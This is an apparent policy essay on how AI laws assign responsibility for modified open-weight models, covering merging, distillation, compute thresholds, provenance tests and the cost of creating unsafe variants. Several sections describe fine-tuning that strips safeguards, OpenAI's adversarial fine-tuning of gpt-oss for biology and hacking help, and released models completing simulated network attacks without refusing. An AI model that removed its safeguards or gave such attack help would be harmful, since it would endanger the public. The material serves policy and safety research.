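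Fine-tuning under SB 1047 required new data, and merging uses none. A merged model would therefore have been a copy with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning", which made it a derivative of each covered parent. Both original developers might have been responsible for a combination that neither had seen, as in Foster's example of a safe model merged with an unsafe one. Under Europe's criterion, the person who merged the models would have a ratio of almost zero, although the Commission could still find the change significant.

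A cumulative count has to avoid counting the same training twice. Suppose two companies each add 10^24 operations to the same 6 × 10^25 model, and someone merges the results. Adding the two companies' totals gives 1.22 × 10^26, enough for a frontier model under the state laws, but counting the original model only once gives 6.2 × 10^25, well below the threshold. The statutes don't specify which method to use.

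In expansion, the modifier adds untrained weights to a trained model and then trains the larger model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20 to 76 percent compared with training from scratch. They suggest lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 if legislators want to account for the largest savings. It is also doubtful whether a model with twice as many weights is still a "copy", as SB 1047's definition of a derivative required.

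### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, usually a larger and more capable model. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without copying any of its weights.

Distillation can require very little computing. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, training a 13-billion-parameter student on all of them would take about 10^21 FLOP, or $1,000 of computing. That figure excludes the cost of training Claude and of the research behind it.

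Nearly every existing test would treat the student as unrelated to its teacher. The final SB 1047 text defined derivatives as copies, and a student trained from its own random weights is not a copy. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the bill's category for changes other than fine-tuning could have included distillation, but that category also required a copy. The bill's earliest version was broader because it excluded only "entirely independently trained" models, which hardly describes a student taught by someone else's model.

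Under Europe's one-third criterion, if the student began as an open-weight model, that model is the original, whatever teacher was used. Under Recital 111, the compute used to generate the teacher's answers might count, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the student model cost more than $5 million. That threshold would have excluded the $1,000 student. The amended act follows California's definition, which doesn't mention distillation, so the provision appears not to have survived.

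Pistillo and Villalobos treat distillation as one of several kinds of model reuse that can deliver comparable abilities with up to about ten times less compute. They cite Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six trained on outputs from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and put its training compute at a tenth of ChatGPT's. They also cite kickstarting, in which a student model learns from existing teacher models and may overtake them. In one experiment, a kickstarted student matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation, a related method that reuses earlier models in reinforcement learning, saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match the earlier model, but only 2 to 5 when the goal was to surpass it.

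A tenfold saving is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. Some of the distillation examples measure how much smaller a student model is, not how much less computing it needs for equal ability. In the paper's plots of performance against computing, the best distilled language models match ordinary ones with 60 percent less computing, a 2.5-fold saving. The paper cautions that most of the experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

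It proposes two corrections. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, however little computing the student used. Or it could divide the threshold by the factor by which using a teacher reduces the student's computing. A tenfold reduction would give thresholds of 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the European Union, while a 2.5-fold reduction would give an American threshold of 4 × 10^25.

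The teacher-based rule covers a company that trains a very large model, never releases it, and sells only a smaller student. But the rule only works if someone knows which model was the teacher. The lower threshold avoids that problem. However, public text already contains a lot of writing by AI models, and if any such text in the training data triggered the lower threshold, it would soon apply to almost everyone.

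Neither correction would make the teacher model's developer responsible for the student model. That seems right, because a developer can at least decide whether to publish its weights, but it has much less control over a competitor that collects millions of its model's answers through ordinary accounts.

### Composer 2 in numbers

Cursor's Composer 2 is an easier case because both Cursor and Moonshot, which developed the base model, confirm where it came from. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's statement that it was proud to "provide the foundation". Moonshot gave no figure for its share of the computing.

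Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, gave the estimate of roughly a quarter, according to VentureBeat. This estimate gives a modification ratio of 3.

Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger described the company's training as "a 4x scale-up". If he meant that the final total was four times the original, his figure agrees with Robinson's. If he meant that Cursor added four times the original, the ratio of added to original training is 4 and Kimi's part is a fifth of the total.

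Fixed thresholds need an absolute number, which the size of the base model can supply. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens, then continued with another 15 trillion of mixed text and images and 0.7 trillion of longer material:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.7 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning and a small amount of separate training for the image-processing part. The stages listed in Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5* article add up to a similar total, about 32 trillion tokens including the image training, if they don't overlap. If 5.9 × 10^24 is a quarter of the total, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25 and the finished model took 2.4 × 10^25.

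| Test | Figure for Composer 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz's "most of the work" | Cursor did 75 percent | Cursor responsible |
| California, June 2024: 25 percent | 300 percent | Not a derivative, but Kimi was too small for the bill to apply |
| California, final text: 3 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Below the line, and Kimi was too small |
| EU: one third | 300 percent | Cursor is a provider if the model is general-purpose |
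| EU systemic risk: 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Above the line if the model is general-purpose |
| California, New York and Illinois: 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^25 | No duties |
| Anthropic's proposal: 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Above the line, subject to the money conditions |

These results don't depend on a precise estimate. The total would reach 10^26 only if Kimi K2.5 had taken 2.5 × 10^25, more than four times the figure above. It would fall below 10^25 only if Kimi K2.5 had taken less than 2.5 × 10^24, which is less than the first 15 trillion tokens alone required. The European result also holds without the inherited computing, because Cursor's own contribution exceeds 10^25.

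Measuring in dollars instead of operations would probably increase Cursor's share. On the assumptions in the first example, a reinforcement learning operation costs 2.5 times as much as a pretraining operation. If Cursor had done only reinforcement learning, on the same chips, the ratio would be 7.5 in dollars instead of 3 in operations. But Cursor also did some pretraining, and it saved money by using newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic.

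The computing share is a poor guide to what Cursor changed, because three-quarters of the computing produced a very large improvement on one test and perhaps almost none on another. On Cursor's own benchmark of coding tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software in several languages, Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi and 73.7 for Composer 2, but Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi, which would reduce the improvement to 0.7 points.

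Cursor did 85 percent of the total computation for Composer 2.5. Using the same estimate for Kimi K2.5, this implies that Cursor added 3.3 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 3.9 × 10^25. That addition would have exceeded SB 1047's fixed threshold if Kimi had been large enough to count as a covered model.

Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new model will take about 4 × 10^26 operations, and every current threshold will apply to it with no need to decide what it inherits from another model. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Cursor has also told two committees of the House of Representatives that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

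### Checking the computing

Robinson gave his estimate while Cursor was answering the accusation that it had repackaged a Chinese model, so the company had a reason to emphasise its own contribution. A modifier facing legal duties would want to downplay its contribution. An authority therefore needs some way to check both parties' figures.

The simplest starting point is for the original developer to disclose its figures, and Europe's fallback figures for cases where the computing is unknown give modifiers a reason to ask. But the original developer may also have an interest in what the figures are. Under California's 25 percent test, a lower figure for the original model would have made it easier for a modifier to reach the threshold and release the original developer from responsibility.

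Outsiders can make an estimate like the one for Kimi K2.5 from published parameter and token counts. The method works best for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they would also need to know how many attempts the model made, how long the attempts were and how many of them the developer used. Companies seldom publish all of this information.

Cloud providers record how many chips a customer rented and for how long. For example, a thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips running for 30 days could perform at most 5.8 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 5 to 35 percent of peak speed, depending on the kind of training, which would put the real number between 2.9 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24, a sevenfold range.

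The records are therefore most useful for ruling companies out. If a modifier's rented chips could not have reached the threshold even at full speed, the authority does not need to investigate further, unless the modifier also has chips elsewhere. If the chips could have reached it, the authority would need the training logs to count the tokens the model processed and to separate training from experiments and from serving customers.

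One run can also leave records with several companies. Cursor's main training job used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the model on clusters in the United States and Europe while it generated its attempts. An authority that asked only one cloud provider for records could miss much of the work.

Company accounts are a rougher check. Denain and Wu got their totals from MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing because they were selling shares to the public. But accounts rarely separate costs by model, and Z.ai's figure left out spending on hardware it owned.

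### Testing descent

The authority can't begin any of these calculations until it knows which model the modifier started from. A developer identified Cursor's base model within hours of the launch by intercepting the product's network traffic, which contained a model name that included "kimi-k2p5". Cursor quickly blocked such interception, as it had with its previous model, so a regulator can't count on identifying the next company's base model this way.

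If the authority can obtain both sets of weights, it can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang, 2025) presents a test for this. The internal units of a neural network have no natural order, so two models that started from separate random weights should match no better in their actual order than after someone shuffles the units of one of them. If they match much better, they almost certainly share an ancestor. The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models. It doesn't show which model came first, but release dates often will.

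When the modifier keeps its weights secret, an outsider can compare only the models' answers. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), give the same prompts to a suspected parent, its possible descendant and a set of unrelated models. If the possible descendant's answers match the suspected parent's significantly more often than the unrelated models' answers do, the test reports a link. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the reported links were real, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of all real links. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to a trillion-parameter model that has had three times its original training.

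That error rate is low enough to justify an inquiry but not to impose duties on a company without further evidence. An authority that can demand documents, such as the European Commission, could use a positive result as grounds for requesting the weights and logs.

Comparing weights would not reveal distillation, because a student model trained from scratch shares none of its teacher's weights. Similar answers are only weak evidence of it. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, possibly because Z.ai trained it on Claude's outputs. But they don't rely much on this observation, because GLM-5 could also have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

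## What it costs to create an unsafe variant

Complete training records would show who paid for a modified model, but not how easily someone could make it dangerous. Two models might each have taken 10^26 operations to train, yet a modifier might need $100 to make one useful to a weapon-maker and $5 million for the other. This cost is the least a given actor must spend on computing, data, skill and time to turn the released model into one that gives serious help towards a named harm.

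### What the price depends on

For a released model M, an actor a and a harm h:

price(M, a, h) = the lowest cost to a of any change that raises M's help with h to the serious level

The actor matters because the same change takes some people more time and money than others. An engineer at an AI company might need an afternoon and $500 of rented chips. Someone who has never trained a model would need the same chips plus months of study, or enough money to hire the engineer. The type of harm matters because a model might need very little work to become useful for cyberattacks and a great deal to become useful for growing a virus.

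The price of creating an unsafe variant is the cost of the cheapest method that works, including methods nobody has tried yet. If a developer makes nine methods cost $10 million each but overlooks a tenth that costs $50, the price is $50. A successful attack therefore shows that the price is no higher than what that attack cost. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one team did not succeed with the methods and budget it had.

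A modifier might spend $20 making a model recite facts found in any university textbook, so a low price is not alarming in itself. Extra help is a separate quantity, the difference between what the unsafe variant contributes to the harm and what the best safe alternative would have contributed. That alternative could be the textbook, a search engine or a model known to be safe, the baseline Mowshowitz proposed in response to Foster's example of merged models.

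Using the best existing open-weight model as the baseline can hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the previous best on a test of weapons knowledge. Each increase is small, but after ten releases the score has risen by 20 points. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study that compared the company's model with other open-weight models. They recommend considering absolute risk as well.

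### Restoring an ability and teaching one

The cost depends heavily on whether the modifier has to restore an ability that safeguards suppress or teach the model a new one. Researchers have repeatedly found that restoring a suppressed ability is cheap. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make the process more onerous.

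Teaching a model an ability means finding suitable data, paying for more training and checking that it can use what it has learned. The data may cost far more than the computing, especially if the modifier has to pay specialists to write it. But Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

### Two hundred thousand tokens against 13 trillion

In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning can begin to change a model's behaviour. It compared this with the 13 trillion tokens used in GPT-4's original training, according to leaked specifications that the committee thought were probably in the right range.

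If every token costs the same to train on, a 25 percent line for that model would be at:

0.25 × 13 trillion = 3.25 trillion tokens

3.25 trillion ÷ 200,000 ≈ 16 million

A modifier could therefore train the model on 16 million times the committee's amount of data before responsibility shifted. Even if the leaked figure for GPT-4's training data was ten times too high, the threshold would still be 1.6 million times the committee's amount.

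The fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have required the original developer to guarantee that its model stayed safe under any fine-tuning below that amount. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

The change in behaviour after 200,000 tokens may be harmless, so that figure does not show how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. The committee expected evidence on this to emerge, which was one reason it wanted a state agency to be able to adjust the threshold.

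### What a little training could add in 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) had already provided some evidence on adding abilities. It analysed 14 ways of improving a finished model to estimate the compute-equivalent gains mentioned earlier.

Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from fine-tuning was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

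| What the model learned from | Fine-tuning as a share of original training | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | 0.01 percent | More than 13 |
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | 0.1 percent | More than 20 |
| A larger model's explanations | 2.5 percent | About 10 |
| Carefully cleaned scientific text | 10 percent | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics |

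The two cheaper changes are more typical, since fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent of the original training. On the tasks where Toolformer gained a factor of 20, matching it without the tools would have taken another 19 times the computing used to train the original model. By that measure, the modifier contributed 95 percent of the result for a thousandth of the original cost. None of the four changes in the table would have reached a 25 percent cost threshold.

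Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. The costs covered computing but not labour. Still, they thought the pattern was strong enough to justify a "safety buffer", meaning that a developer would start taking precautions somewhat before a model reached the level of capability the developer considered dangerous.

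The 2023 figures may overstate how much a modifier can add today. A model that had never used a browser had a lot to gain from learning to use one, but developers now do much of this training before release. OpenAI's 2025 study measured how much a modifier could still add in two dangerous fields.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it dangerous. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should test a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could make.

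Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could not have trained a comparable model from scratch.

For biology, they trained the model on specialist tasks and taught it to use a web browser better. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the study's main biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, with browsing.

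Wallace and colleagues had less success improving the model's hacking. They trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Without hints, no version completed any of the simulated network attacks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Most of the model's failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work on long tasks.

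OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In August 2025, creating a variant that could give a novice this much help therefore appeared to cost more than OpenAI had spent on the attempt.

A different team might have found a cheaper method. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small datasets and used simple tools, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

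The assumed seven-figure budget is less than $10 million, so under SB 1047's final text this attacker would have had no duties even if the attack had succeeded.

As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They also found no standard procedure for such tests.

### Filtering dangerous material out of training

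A developer can try to make an unsafe variant more expensive to create by preventing the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

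Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version discarded all of the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main dataset's documents. A gentler version, which they used in the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The filtered models performed much worse than the unfiltered model on the removed topics and equally well on unrelated subjects.

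O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps, or updates to the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards had been added after their original training, and they were still resistant when the experiment ended. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

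The defence was strong by the standards of the field, but the attack was small, using 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. A 25 percent threshold for the same model would be 137.5 billion tokens, 450 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. Their experiment shows that creating an unsafe variant by this method would cost more than roughly $100 in computing, but not how much more.

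How the price would grow with the size of the model is uncertain. Training the largest Llama 3 on the same 305 million tokens would cost about $740 at 10^18 operations per dollar. If the attacker instead needed the same 0.06 percent of the number of tokens used in the original training, the cost would be about $20,000. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which favours the attacker, and they may pick up more from any dangerous text that the filter misses.

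Filtering also doesn't stop someone from giving the model the missing information along with the question. The filtered models did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, blocked this method, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the extra help may be limited in such cases, because someone who can find the right document can also read it. This is convincing for a simple fact, but less so for a technical paper that a novice could find and not understand, since the model's explanation might then be the most useful part. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model without background knowledge uses retrieved documents as well as one that has it.

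The tests also limit what the experiment can show. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological threats, not attempts to plan or make anything. On the full set of questions, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave the correct one 46 percent of the time, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. A cost estimate based on these tests covers only recovering knowledge, which is one part of giving serious help.

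OpenAI had less encouraging results with filtering. It applied an existing filter for hazardous material to gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced. Casper and colleagues take the two results to mean that the details of the filtering matter. Removing whole areas of science seems to work better than removing niche topics or examples of bad behaviour. Hacking is particularly difficult to filter because attacking software and defending it require closely related knowledge.

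### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities without damaging its general programming ability. It announced the model in October 2026 and called it its most capable open-weight model of its size class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks.

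*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and compared the two models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 percent |

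The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it still solved four in five tasks. Its performance dropped from just above that of DeepSeek's open model to just below. This matches Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability.

Moonshot's standard concerns extra help, not price. Recovering half of the lost ability would bring a modified model level with DeepSeek's, and recovering all of it would make it the strongest of the four. The scores do not show what either would cost. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If the base already contains much of what Moonshot later filtered out, a modifier might only need to restore the ability, which would be cheaper than teaching it.

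Moonshot raised Kimi's score on this test from 33.3 to 90.5 percent without starting from a new base model, which shows that later training can still add a great deal. It used substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. OpenAI, by contrast, could barely improve gpt-oss's hacking. Another company with similar skills and equipment could attempt what Moonshot did, using Kimi K3's published weights. But without a figure for Moonshot's spending, the result doesn't show how much that would cost.

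### Models that need no modification

Government testers have examined both Kimi models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens.

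Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a separate test with 41 vulnerabilities in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the strongest models did so in about half the tasks.

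Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment reports no fine-tuning, and for these tasks none was necessary.

In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, although neither completed the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the testers switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as released. Kimi never refused, and a successful attack cost about $42.

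The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the tasks in a private assessment by the non-profit SaferAI. The tasks involved offensive hacking and biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

The $42 is the cost of using Kimi without modifying it. For attacks like these, an unsafe variant costs nothing to create because the released model already gives the help. Strictly speaking, there is no unsafe variant, and so no modifier to share responsibility with. A simulated office network is much easier to attack than a power grid, so creating a variant that helps cause a catastrophe may cost well above zero, but only if the original developer kept the released model from giving some of that help.

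### Setting a minimum price

A regulator could allow developers to publish a model's weights only if, for each named harm, creating an unsafe variant would cost more than a set amount, such as $1 million. Unlike a share test, this rule would directly address cheap fine-tunes. It would also fit the view of Williams and colleagues, who expect that regulation will have to require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, but warn that such duties could make developers too restrictive. The rule would not settle who is responsible for an unsafe variant that someone creates anyway.

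The regulator would first have to decide which attacker's costs to measure. The fear is that AI will let unskilled people do what only experts can do now, and those people can download an unsafe variant once a skilled group has published it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. For an open-weight model, the rule should therefore use the cost to the most skilled group likely to publish an unsafe variant. For a fine-tuning service, where the changed weights stay on the company's servers, the customer's own cost matters more.

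The rule would not need to cover every attacker. A government that can train its own comparable model gains less from using someone else's. OpenAI excluded such attackers from its study by considering only attackers who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The minimum also determines how much the testing costs. To support a claim that making a model dangerous costs more than $1 million, testers have to spend about $1 million trying to do it and fail. Testing three methods for each of four harms would cost $12 million. That is a lot, but a developer that has spent $100 million on training could perhaps afford it. The same programme at SB 1047's limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, or about $30 million per attempt, would cost $360 million. The committee was right to doubt that a developer could guarantee safety up to that limit. A lower minimum is a weaker guarantee, but it can be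 tested.

The cost of creating an unsafe variant is better measured in dollars than in operations, because a dollar figure includes data and skill. The regulator would need standard labour rates, so that a company could not make its model look safer by paying its testers more. It would also need a common measure for attacks, which researchers currently report in tokens, steps, computing or effort.

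The cost estimate may also depend on who does the testing. The original developer has the weights and usually the best training software, but it also has an interest in seeing the attack fail. According to Casper and colleagues, people who design safeguards added after training often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the safeguards, even the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Examples and steps are different units, but the gap still suggests that a developer's own estimate of the cost will tend to be too high.

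Outside testers need access to the weights before release. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A developer could instead supply the weights and equipment and let the outside testers choose the data and methods. The testers should keep some of these secret, because a developer that knows the exact test can build a safeguard that works only against that test. Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing models in stages. A developer could offer fine-tuning as a service for a few months and see what people do with it before publishing the weights.

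Finally, the cost of creating an unsafe variant will fall after a model is released. A model that barely passes at release could fail a year later. By then, the AI Security Institute notes, the developer can no longer improve the model's safeguards or withdraw it.

Cheaper computing lowers the cost of an attack. If a dollar buys g times as many operations each year as the year before, an attack that costs P today will cost P/g^t after t years. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a dollar bought between 1.7 and 3.4 times as much computing in 2026 as in 2024, so g is between about 1.3 and 1.8. The table shows how much an attack must cost at release to still cost at least $1 million in later years.

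| Years the minimum must hold | Slower fall in computing costs | Faster fall in computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.3 million | $1.8 million |
| 3 | $2.2 million | $6.3 million |
| 5 | $3.8 million | $21 million |

These figures assume that computing is the only cost. Specialists' wages may not fall as fast as computing prices, but a newly published dataset or a better method could cut the total cost suddenly. Yearly tests of models already released would show how fast the cost was actually falling. Released weights cannot be recalled, but the regulator could use the results to set the minimum for the next release and to warn hospitals, software companies and others who would have to defend against the harm.

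Even a high modification cost delays attackers for only a limited time. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. An attacker who cannot afford to modify one company's model may only have to wait until another company, perhaps in a country without the rule, publishes an equally capable model that refuses no requests.

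## Should the original developer answer for a cheap fine-tune?

If someone can turn a released model into an unsafe variant for $100, the low price does not determine who should answer for the resulting harm. The modifier chose to make the change, but the original developer built the model, perhaps for $100 million, and chose to release it. Mowshowitz is the clearest advocate of holding the original developer responsible, and most of the objections to his view came up in the 2024 dispute over SB 1047.

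### The argument for yes

Mowshowitz did not set out his case in formal steps, but his comments on the bill amount to this argument:

1. The original developer did nearly all the work behind the unsafe variant.
2. By releasing the model, the developer made the harm much cheaper to cause.
3. The developer could foresee that someone would make the change.
4. So a model that people can make unsafe at nominal cost was not safe to release, and its developer should answer for the consequences.

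He also asked why the law should let anyone release a highly capable open-weight model if nobody can build one that withstands a quick and cheap conversion.

### Derivative status and liability

Under SB 1047, whether a cheaply fine-tuned model counted as a derivative determined only whose tests and safeguards had to take it into account. People often confuse this with whether the original developer is liable for the harm the model does. Mowshowitz himself wrote in June 2024 as if a developer that had done most of the work would automatically bear the consequences.

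To hold the developer liable under the final text in AGORA, the Attorney General also had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care. Collecting a fine generally also required showing that the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The table applies these rules to a harmful $100 fine-tune, ignoring the slip in the final definition of a derivative.

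| Original model | Is the fine-tuned copy a derivative? | Is the original developer liable? |
|---|---|---|
| A covered model whose developer tested it well and found no cheap attack | Yes | Probably not |
| A covered model whose developer knew of the $100 attack and released it anyway | Yes | Probably, under both the bill and negligence law |
| A model too small for the bill to cover | No | Not under the bill, but possibly under negligence law |

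Someone can therefore agree that a cheap fine-tune is derivative and still deny that the original developer should pay for the harm.

### The blank book

Premise 1 is true if "work" means computing. When a modifier spends $500 on a model that cost $100 million, the original developer has paid 99.9995 percent of the total. Moran uses the comparison with a blank book to question whether that share matters. If a developer teaches its model no chemistry and a user then fine-tunes it on chemical weapons manuals, the dangerous knowledge comes from the user's fine-tuning, even though the developer did nearly all the computing.

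Mowshowitz rejected the comparison for cheap fine-tunes, with some reason. If so little training is enough, the model must already have had most of what it needed to turn the manuals into usable help, such as the ability to read technical prose and answer a novice's questions. Paper has no such abilities. Blank books are also easy to get, so selling one more makes little difference to anyone's plans.

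This reply leaves out the work behind the manuals. Chemists may have spent years on the methods they describe, and the cost of the fine-tune includes none of that. Mowshowitz partly addressed this by asking whether the fine-tuned model helped substantially more than the manuals alone. A model that notices and corrects a novice's mistake may add a great deal, but one that only recites the manuals adds almost nothing, even though the original developer paid 99.9995 percent of the computing cost.

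The developer's large share of the cost does not by itself show that it should answer for a cheap fine-tune. Building a car costs far more than the fuel a driver burns to run someone over with it, yet few people would blame the car maker. The large share does show that the developer had more opportunity to prevent harm. It chose the training data, could have filtered it, and could afford to test the result, while a modifier with $500 could do very little of this. That is a good reason to give the developer duties before release, but a weaker reason to blame it for whatever happens afterwards.

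### Cheaper than what?

Premise 2 depends on a comparison, because a model makes a harm easier to cause only relative to some other way of causing it. California legislators changed that comparison three times in 2024.

SB 1047 at first counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The baseline was a world with no covered models. Mowshowitz explained the reason with two invented companies whose models give equal help with cyberattacks. If the baseline included the rival's model, each company could say that the criminals would have used the other one, and neither would be responsible.

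But comparing against a baseline of no covered models makes too many models look dangerous. A model that handles payroll or email makes nearly every project easier, including criminal ones. The same problem arises in Foster's example, where developer C cheaply combines developer A's safe model with developer B's unsafe one, because part of what C gains over that baseline comes from A.

Mowshowitz's alternative baseline is models already known to be safe, and using it can clear A of responsibility. If C could have got the same result by combining B's model with any of several safe ones, A's model added nothing and B is responsible. The 5 June amendment adopted much the same baseline, using models that qualified for a limited duty exemption.

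The new baseline does not always protect A. Even if A's model is safe alone, it adds something to the combination if it is more capable than the other safe models or is the only one that can be merged with B's.

The baseline is also partly circular. Suppose two companies' models are equally good at planning attacks and no other model comes close. If both count as safe, both pass, because each adds nothing to what the other already allows. But the rule is equally consistent with both failing, since each adds a great deal if neither counts as safe. Someone first has to establish that certain models are safe by comparing what people can do with them to what people can do without any covered model.

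The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection criticized the existing wording for a different reason. It warned that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator could just as easily have used a knife themselves. The committee narrowed the exclusion to information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. It admitted that this was imperfect, since information found online might have come from another advanced model.

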